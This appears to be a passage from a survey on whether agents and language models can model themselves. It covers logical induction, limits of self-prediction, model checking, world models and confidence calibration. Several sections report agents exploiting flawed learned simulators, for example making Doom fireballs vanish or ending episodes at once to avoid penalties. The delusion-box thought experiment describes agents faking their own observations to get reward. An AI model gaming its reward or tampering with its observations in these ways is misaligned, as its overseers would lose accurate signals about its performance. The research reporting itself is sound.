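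Ahrenbach proposes dropping positive introspection, which blocks step 2 of the proof. In one version, the agent believes a claim only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows the claim is true. The resulting agent sometimes fails to recognise its own beliefs, which is realistic.

The repair doesn't work for knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem, and these two rules are inconsistent with self-reference. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know λ. This proves λ, so the agent knows λ, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use positive introspection. It is a version of the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960.

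One can also keep Löb's theorem and give up general self-trust. The logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner modest if it trusts a belief only when it has grounds for it. Such reasoners can still cooperate with each other. Ahrenbach cites work by Barasz and colleagues on programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if it can find a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The programs can verify this reasoning, so they can prove □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, they can then prove φ, so both cooperate.

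### Prices instead of proofs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) seeks high probability instead of the proof that Löb's reasoner sought. This first required addressing a gap in probability theory, which doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent Bayesian must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of its premise, so it must already be certain of the digit. Real reasoners have to calculate the digit, and they need sensible probabilities until they do.

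Their solution is to treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares in response to the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. "Possible" here means consistent with what the theorem-prover has established so far. A trader is efficient if, roughly, the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

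Such a market learns because no trader can profit from its pricing errors forever. Suppose a simple program prints an endless series of theorems whose proofs are very long, and the market keeps pricing them at 70 cents. A trader could buy each one as it appears and collect $1 when its proof arrives. Since this can't go on forever, the prices must approach $1, even if the proofs arrive much later. Similarly, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because at any other price a trader could profit by always buying or always selling.

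Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build one. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, limits the losses each can run up, and combines them into a single firm, giving smaller weights to traders further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, so could the firm. The algorithm then works out how the firm would respond to any set of prices and chooses prices at which the firm's trades on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain is therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or one dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

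Suitable prices exist because the traders must adjust their trades gradually as prices change. A trader that buys 0.6 − x shares at a price of x dollars (or sells, if that number is negative) makes no trade at 60 cents, so 60 cents is a safe price to offer it. For a large firm trading many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing. Without the restriction, there might be no such prices. For example, a trader that bought a share at any price up to 60 cents and sold one at any higher price would trade at every price.

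A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also becomes confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, as far as Gödel's theorem allows. Suppose arithmetic is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. As n increases, the inductor's probability that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1. But its probability that no such proof exists at any length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove that claim.

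### What a logical inductor expects of itself

A reasoner has a minimal form of self-trust if it doesn't expect its opinion to move in a particular direction. A logical inductor achieves this in the long run, as its current probability for a sentence comes to equal the average probability it expects to assign later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this isn't enough for a reasoner to trust its future self. A reasoner could be 50% sure of a sentence while being convinced that it will eventually calculate the answer and get it backwards, assigning 0% if the sentence is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected future probability would still be 50%, even though it doesn't trust its future self.

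Theorem 4.12.4 of *Logical Induction* rules this out:

𝔼ₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ[Ind(ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, f(n) is some later day, and ℙ_f(n)(φₙ) is the probability the inductor will give the sentence φₙ on that day. The term 1(φₙ) equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Ind rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes the threshold pₙ. The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the last expectation shows that the probability of the sentence now, given that the inductor will later put it above pₙ, is roughly at least pₙ. For example, an inductor that gives a conjecture 30% today would give it about 95% or more on learning that next year it will consider the conjecture more than 95% likely.

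The soft switch is there because of sentences about the inductor's own probabilities. An example is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents". If traders expect a low price, the share is likely to pay out, so they buy and the price rises. If they expect a high price, they sell and it falls. As n increases, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can work out which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to someone whose friend has a brain scanner and asks them how likely it is that "at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%".

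The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold, as the sentence "on day f(n), I will give this sentence a probability below 50%" shows. If the inductor learns on day n that the probability will be 50% or more, the sentence must be false. The right probability for it now is then close to 0, so deferring to the future self would be a mistake. A soft threshold avoids the paradox because the inductor defers to its future self without knowing that self's exact probability. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it can't tell which side of 50% that probability will fall on, so it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

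Self-trust of this kind isn't evidence of accuracy on its own. Dawid's Bayesian was certain of its own calibration whatever the weather did. A logical inductor's trust is better founded, because its prices converge to the truth about whatever the theorem-prover settles. But the inductor learns from the sentences the theorem-prover has proved, so it can be no more reliable than the axioms used to prove them. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. An inductor that learned from proofs using this extra axiom would become certain of a falsehood, and Theorem 4.12.4 would still apply to it.

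The theorem also gives no date by which the trust is deserved. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with random numbers, because only its long-run behaviour counts. There is also no general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, and calculate a day after which the sentence would stay above that price if it were provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was too low after its deadline. One search or the other would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide whether any given sentence is provable.

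The algorithm finds its probabilities by brute-force search, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". It also makes no decisions, so the chemical-plant controller would still need a rule for acting on those probabilities. Nobody has shown that a trained neural network satisfies the logical induction criterion, so the self-trust theorem gives no reason to believe a language model when it expresses confidence in its own later conclusions.

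### A question that every device gets wrong

Self-trust aside, a reasoner cannot predict itself perfectly. For example, a computer might have a screen that can display only "yes" or "no". At eleven o'clock it is asked whether the screen will read "no" at noon, and whatever it displays at noon is its answer. "Yes" is wrong because the screen then doesn't read "no", and "no" is wrong because it does. The computer would still be wrong if it had more time or a faster processor, or if it were told in advance what it was going to display.

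The opposite question, whether the screen will read "yes", is impossible to get wrong. A coin toss would do as well as the computer on both questions, so its answers are no evidence of how well it knows itself.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) turns the first question into a theorem about anything that observes, predicts or remembers. It defines an inference device as something with a setup (its configuration, including the question put to it) and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a fact about the world, such as whether the sky is cloudy at noon, if for each possible value of that fact there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is this the value?" The guarantee has to hold in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that setup. The definition is generous, since a device counts as inferring the fact even if it was answering some other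 question and was right by accident.

Even so, no device can infer everything. Suppose the fact to be inferred is the device's own conclusion, Y. To answer "is Y no?" correctly, the device would need Y to be yes exactly when Y is no, which is impossible. The proof makes no assumptions about the laws of physics or the power of the computer, and it doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. It applies even to inferences about past events. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to claim that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict everything, since it couldn't reliably do so from inside the universe it was predicting.

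Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that this limit remains even if a second device is built to answer the questions the first cannot, and an overseer decides which device to consult. The overseer and its devices together make up one larger device, and there is a question that this larger device cannot answer.

He also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest. A monitoring system could still predict a model's answers perfectly, as long as the model couldn't also predict the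 monitor's.

Of the results in this section, only Wolpert's covers trained networks directly, because a network running on a computer is a physical device. But it implies very little about how well they perform. Although it excludes a device that is right about everything, a network could still be right about every question anyone would want to ask. Wolpert shows that for any particular fact, there is some possible device that infers it, and he accepts that his limits are often irrelevant to people who only care about a given set of questions.

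### Too small to hold the world

An agent that is part of the world also has too little memory to represent everything in it. A robot with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible memory states. If the warehouse around it has 1,001 independent yes-or-no features, there are twice as many possible warehouses as memory states, so some different warehouses must produce the same memory state. The robot also cannot use half of its memory to keep a complete, up-to-date record of all of its memory, unless the contents are regular enough to compress. A fixed design is easier to store than a changing state. Programmers have written many programs that print their own complete source code, so a robot might store a perfect description of how it was built and still be unable to track everything happening inside it.

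The reasoner's world-model must therefore treat some different situations as the same. This is harmless if the situations differ only in where dust has settled, but not if one of them has a loose wheel.

A reasoner with a small memory can still consider a wide range of hypotheses. The short phrase "every possible computer program" covers a vast number of possible worlds without the reasoner having to store each one. How well a Bayesian learner predicts in the long run depends greatly on whether its hypotheses include the truth. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a version of this condition a "grain of truth", which requires the learner to assign a probability above zero to the process that generates its observations.

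A very small grain is enough. Suppose the learner's forecast is a weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts, and the true hypothesis μ starts with weight w. The probability ξ that the learner gives to any sequence of observations x is then at least w times the probability that μ gives it:

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of w, and we measure a forecaster's loss as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The learner's total loss can then exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w). With w = 1/1000, that is about 10 bits, however long the learner runs. If w = 0, the bound disappears, and no amount of data can raise the weight above zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it.

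The condition is hard to meet when the world contains other learners. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game every day, and each starts out believing that the other follows one of ten fixed routines. Both adjust their play to what they learn, so neither follows a fixed routine, and each has given the other's actual strategy a probability of zero. They could widen their hypotheses to include players who learn about fixed routines, but then each of them becomes a player who learns about learners, which the wider range still leaves out.

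AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same problem. It considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe (a Solomonoff prior). But AIXI itself isn't computable, so an environment containing a second AIXI needn't be among its hypotheses.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a solution in 2016 that uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never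 output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle answering at random. The logical inductor avoids its paradox in much the same way, by settling on a price of 80 cents.

A learner that averages over all the programs allowed to consult such an oracle can itself be one of those programs, so its hypotheses include itself and other learners like it. However, no ordinary program can implement the oracle. A program can approximate it increasingly well, but nobody can tell in general when an approximation has become correct.

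*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, November 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to agents that are part of the world they model. These agents predict their own future actions as well as their observations, so they have to learn about themselves along with everything else. The grain-of-truth condition requires their hypotheses to include worlds with agents like themselves, which a reflective oracle makes possible. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about what another agent running a similar algorithm will do. In some games, this leads agents to cooperate where agents that regard themselves as separate from the world would not. Idealised agents that start from a Solomonoff prior can form consistent predictions of each other, including predictions of each other's predictions to any depth.

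These results concern what reasoners with unlimited computation could do in principle. An agent that averages over every program needs more computation than any real machine can perform, while a trained network has a fixed number of weights and a finite training set. Neither the 2016 construction nor the 2025 framework shows that a trained network can represent an accurate model of itself, or of a world that contains other networks.

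## How can an agent tell that its model of the environment is wrong?

An agent can often check its predictions by waiting for the outcome. If a warehouse robot predicts that a lift will succeed, it finds out a few seconds later whether the prediction was right. Statisticians use such outcomes to test a model with a predictive check, a method that George Box and Donald Rubin developed in the early 1980s. They calculate the probability, under the model, of a result at least as extreme as the one they observed. If that probability is very low, they look for a fault in the model.

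Suppose the robot's model gives every lift a 10% chance of failure, independent of the other lifts. In 100 lifts, the robot should see about 10 failures, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If it sees 20, that is about 3.3 standard deviations above the expected number. Under the model, the probability of 20 or more failures is about 0.2%, so either something rare has happened or the model is wrong.

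This check can fail because the number of dropped boxes doesn't come from the robot's model, whereas Roxanne compared her gauge only with beliefs she had taken from it. The method can still look circular because the 0.2% comes from the model under test, and *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) quotes a textbook passage in which Gelman and colleagues call it "a self-consistency check".

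This check is weaker if the robot has already fitted its model to the same data. A robot that sees 20 failures in 100 lifts, changes its estimate to 20% and then checks that estimate against the same lifts will find a perfect match. Bayesian statisticians often do something similar in a posterior predictive check, where they fit a model to data, simulate new data from it and compare the two. Because the fit has already pulled the model towards the data, the p-values tend to bunch around 0.5 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1, so a faulty model can pass. Testing the model on lifts that weren't used to fit it avoids this problem.

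Even with new data, a check finds only the kind of fault it is designed to detect. Suppose a robot expects to fail 10 of 100 lifts and does, but the failures always come in pairs because a slipping gripper drops two boxes before it resets. Checking the total would not reveal the fault, but counting how often one failure directly follows another would. With five pairs, this happens at least five times. If the 10 failures were spread at random among the 100 lifts, it would happen 0.9 times on average, and five or more times in only about one case in 3,000.

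However, someone has to think of counting consecutive failures. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says there is no general way to choose which checks to run. It recommends "severe tests", which are likely to fail if the model would give misleading answers to the most important questions. A robot that designs its own checks has to guess from what it already knows where it might be wrong, and it may never have considered that one failure could cause another.

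### When every hypothesis is false

Ordinary Bayesian updating only compares hypotheses with each other, so it can miss an error that a predictive check would catch. Suppose the robot considers just two failure rates, 10% and 40%, and starts with even odds between them. The true rate is 20%. Each failure is four times as likely under the 40% hypothesis, and each success is 1.5 times as likely under the 10% hypothesis. After 20 failures and 80 successes, the odds in favour of 10% are 1.5⁸⁰ / 4²⁰, or about 111 to 1. The robot is now 99% sure that the rate is 10%, although 20 failures is 3.3 standard deviations above the 10 expected at that rate.

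More data would make the robot more certain. In simple cases like this, a Bayesian learner converges on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, even if none is true. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true rate q and a hypothesis p is:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 0.2, this is 0.044 for the 10% hypothesis and 0.092 for the 40% hypothesis. The difference, about 0.047, is the average amount each lift adds to the log odds.

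If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose the true failure rate is 50% and the hypotheses are 25% and 75%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 25% by three, and each failure divides them by three. A run of 55 successes and 45 failures is ordinary, but it gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of 25%. If failures later outnumber successes by enough, the learner can become just as sure of 75%.

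Even if none of a learner's hypotheses is true, it can still predict almost as well as the best of them, because the log₂(1/w) bound on its extra loss applies to any hypothesis with starting weight w. But even the best hypothesis may predict badly. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, therefore place model checking in the tradition of deducing a theory's consequences and trying to refute the theory. The robot in the first example needs to notice that 20 failures are too many for its current hypotheses to explain and add a new one, which Bayes' rule alone cannot do.

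### Choosing plans by their scores

A further problem is that an agent tends to overrate the plans it chooses using its world-model. Suppose a robot considers 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average. The model isn't biased, so a check on randomly chosen plans would find nothing wrong. The robot overrates the winner because it picked the plan with the largest positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the robot considers more plans. With 10,000 worthless plans, the highest score averages about 3.9.

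Choosing the plan with the highest score still helps if the plans differ in value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, then on average the top-scoring plan of 100 has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8.

A second model can expose the overrating only if it makes different errors. Suppose its errors also have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation with the first model's errors is r. Each error is then r times the first model's error on the same plan, plus an unrelated part. The unrelated part did not affect which plan was chosen, so it averages zero for the chosen plan. The second model therefore still rates the worthless plan at about 2.5r, or 2.0 when r is 0.8.

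*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that when scores and true values are both on a standard scale and jointly normal, the top-scoring candidate's expected true value is its expected score times the correlation between scores and true values. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore deliver half the gain of a perfect judge. In the paper's test on small computer programs, such a judge delivered only about 32% of a perfect judge's gain when choosing among 4,096 candidates. The formula treats errors as random noise, but real errors often have a pattern that selection can exploit.

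### Agents that exploit their own simulators

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game.

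They varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random the imitation is:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the imitated monsters never fired, so the agent had no reason to learn to dodge. In the real game it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random, which scored 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the imitation harder to exploit, and at 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in training. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best setting, because scores in the imitation were highest at 0.10.

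*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite of their true order. The paper proves that when an agent can adjust its policy continuously, its world model either ranks every pair of policies correctly or reverses at least one pair, unless the model is a useless one that rates every policy the same. Apart from that exception, a model can't rate two unequal policies the same without also reversing some pair. The theorem doesn't show that an agent will find a reversed pair, or that the mistake will do much harm.

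The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. No pair of policies will be reversed by more than ε in both the model and reality if the effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

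For ε = 1, a model with an error of 1% is safe for 11 steps, and a model with an error of 0.01% is safe for 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold. An agent can't apply the formula using its model alone, because δ is the distance between that model and the world.

### Accurate predictions, failed robots

A learned simulator can predict recorded data well and still be bad for training a robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied a network that predicts how ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move in response to commands. Singh built new versions of the network from a 200-second recording of simulated walking that the developers had released. Policies trained inside three of these versions earned higher predicted rewards (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than a policy trained in the developers' own version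 (2.07). In a separate physics simulation, the three policies fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the developers' version fell in 10% of episodes.

The recording contained no falls for the networks to learn from, and they predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. The failed policies had also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those the developers' own trained policy visited. Checking the networks against recorded walking could not have revealed how badly they predicted such situations.

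Singh then trained 18 copies of the developers' network further on data from the physics simulation. All 18 became more accurate at predicting one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk properly, including the three with the lowest one-step error. How well the developers' trained policy followed commands inside each copy was a much better guide to which copies produced walking policies. This test requires a policy that is already known to work, and it may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the network in which that policy was trained. Singh's evidence covers one robot and one gait, without any tests on hardware.

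Looking further ahead can also reveal errors that a one-step check misses, because a simulator uses its own predictions as input. After Singh removed 30% of the weights from a set of networks, their predictions one step ahead (a fiftieth of a second) kept 90% of their advantage over a forecast of no change. Their predictions two seconds ahead kept 39% of it, and at 7.4 seconds they were worse than that forecast.

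### Using disagreement as a warning

One defence is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and distrust predictions on which they disagree. A planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward. MOReL, a method from 2020, goes further and ends a simulated run when it reaches a situation where the models disagree too much.

ANYmal's developers added an ensemble of five predictors to their system. Singh found that disagreement among the five ranked errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly underestimated their size. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one of the ensemble's estimated standard deviations, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate.

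Multiplying the disagreement by a constant doesn't solve this, because the factor needed was 6.6 one step ahead and 31 at 100 steps. A penalty of the right size for the near future is therefore too small later on. One reason is that 89% of the parameters each of the five predictors uses are common to all five. Another is that the system feeds all five the same average prediction at every step, which keeps their errors from diverging. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps but still far too confident.

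Each predictor also estimates its own uncertainty, but the training method pushes that estimate towards zero. The system draws a random prediction with mean μ and estimated standard deviation σ, then penalises its squared distance from the actual outcome y. The expected penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, even if the outcomes are noisy.

Too strong a penalty causes a different failure. In a simulator trained on six million steps of physics data, the penalty for disagreement exceeded the reward the policy could get from walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated episode immediately. The average episode length fell from 228 steps to one.

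Singh also tested signals that might warn, during a run, that the simulator had become worse than a forecast of no change, but none worked. Correcting the simulator with the robot's true state at each warning left more error than making the same number of corrections at fixed intervals. Ensembles seem more useful for steering a planner away from unfamiliar situations than for detecting when a particular prediction is unreliable. They can also miss a danger that is absent from all their training data. If the data include no falls, for example, every member may wrongly predict that the robot will stay upright.

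*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose predicted value is furthest from its true value. This targets the errors a planner would exploit, but it requires information about the policies' true values.

### The map inside a taxi driver

A language model has no separate simulator that an engineer could run, so researchers have to infer its world model from its outputs or internal activity. Checking only its next output can be very misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall. A model that chooses columns at random, without any representation of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions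 because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan written as sequences of compass directions. Nearly 100% of the models' next turns were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. The researchers then took pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. On this test, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1, and a model trained on random routes scored 0.50. The street map they reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

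The researchers tested the models on detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's success rate from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-route model still completed about half its journeys with 75% of its turns replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-route model had a much better map than its directions suggested. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new location. Its main fault was losing track of its position, especially on long journeys when the destination was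 still far away, a situation that was rare in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised its success under detours from 63% to 72%.

This is good evidence that a bad route doesn't prove the map is bad. But it doesn't show that the shortest-route model has a good map, since the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in that model. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the random-route model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If it mistakes one for another, its next turn is often still legal. This prevents some illegal turns, but it also hides the mistake from anyone who checks only whether the next turn is legal.

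Both groups needed the real street map to run these tests. Without the map, a taxi could check whether two routes led to the same place by driving them, but it couldn't learn this from its own directions alone.

### Simulators that grade robots

Developers now use learned video simulators to estimate how well robot policies would perform in the real world, because testing them there is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its simulator preserved the ranking of policies but was less reliable at showing realistic contact with objects. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results over eight policies, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 for policies with a wide range of success rates.

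These figures are encouraging, but a correlation over six policies is imprecise. A standard 95% interval around 0.983 runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right, because a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate would still have a perfect correlation.

Learned simulators tend to err on the optimistic side. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared them with a conventional physics simulator and found that the baseline models often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. On the line fitted to their predictions, a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. DreamTrue's training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both simulators it tested made tasks look easier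 than they were, though it used only three policies, with five real attempts per policy on each task.

A policy is harder to evaluate in a simulator that it has had a chance to exploit. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator received each policy's actions as a complete sequence, so the policy couldn't react to the simulator's mistakes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new situations or exploits an artefact. Singh's failed policies, for example, were trained inside the simulators that overrated them. A developer could therefore reasonably use these simulators to compare policies trained elsewhere, but would need real trials before relying on a simulator's score for a policy trained inside it.

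### Observations that an agent can control

Real observations can also fail to test a model if the agent decides what they will be. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to change what it observes. An agent built to maximise the reward it observes would set the box to show the maximum reward, and one built to predict its observations correctly would use the box to make them easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one built to seek knowledge of its environment behaved as its designers would have hoped.

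A robot could cover its camera and predict a black image. Its predictions would always be right, so it would pass any predictive check. But the image would be black whether the robot's model of the warehouse was good or bad, so by Bayes' rule the successful predictions would not change the odds that the model is good.

Less extreme behaviour can also hide errors. A robot that wrongly believes it can't lift tall boxes may avoid them, and lifting short boxes will never correct the belief. If it does try a tall box but grips it timidly because it expects to drop it, the weak grip may cause a failure that seems to confirm the belief.

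An agent can still learn from observations that it influences, and experiments depend on this. When a robot pushes a tall box near the top, it affects what its camera will record, but its prediction of whether the box will tip over can be wrong.

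## Do language models know what they know and what they can do?

When a language model gives its answers a 90% chance of being right, it is making a forecast about itself, and anyone with an answer key can check whether about 90% of those answers are right. Researchers first ran such tests on trivia and exam questions, and more recently on agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. Most models report higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong, though the difference is often small. On agent tasks, the success rates they predict are usually far higher than the ones they achieve.

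### Ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as it does any other text, so the figure may reflect how people usually express confidence and have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it writes. Before producing each token (a word or part of a word), the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a question has lettered options and the network assigns "B" a probability of 80%, a researcher can treat 80% as its confidence in B. Open questions are harder because the network may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington" for the first American president.

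A researcher can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers mean the same thing. Seven matching answers would count as 70% confidence. But this method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of showing a model its own answer to a question and asking whether the answer is true or false. The probability that the model gives to "true" is called P(True). It separated right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, and it worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

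Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The models did this well on the kinds of question used in training, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on other kinds. A model could succeed at this by judging how hard a question is for anybody, without knowing anything about itself. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model predicted its own success only somewhat better than it predicted the other's.

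Two other methods don't ask the model how confident it is. In the first, researchers penalize wrong answers or let the model pass questions to a teammate, and then see which questions it attempts. The second uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. To train one, a researcher marks many of the model's answers against an answer key and fits the classifier to distinguish the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones.

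### The right order at the wrong level

Suppose an agent attempts two kinds of task. It estimates a 90% chance of success on the first kind and succeeds 60% of the time. On the second kind, it estimates 70% and succeeds 40% of the time. It ranks the two kinds correctly, but both estimates are 30 points too high. Someone with a record of the outcomes could make the estimates perfectly calibrated by subtracting 30 points from each.

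Without that correction, the agent will make bad decisions even though it ranks tasks well. If each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, a task is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 50%. The agent will accept both kinds of task and lose an average of 20 cents on each one of the second kind.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In this example, 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures come from the first kind of task. A random success therefore has the higher confidence with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

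Subtracting 30 points from every estimate makes the forecasts exactly right for each kind of task, but the AUROC stays at 0.60. A low AUROC can therefore mean that a model judges its chances badly, or that its success depends partly on luck that can't be predicted.

### What a probe can find

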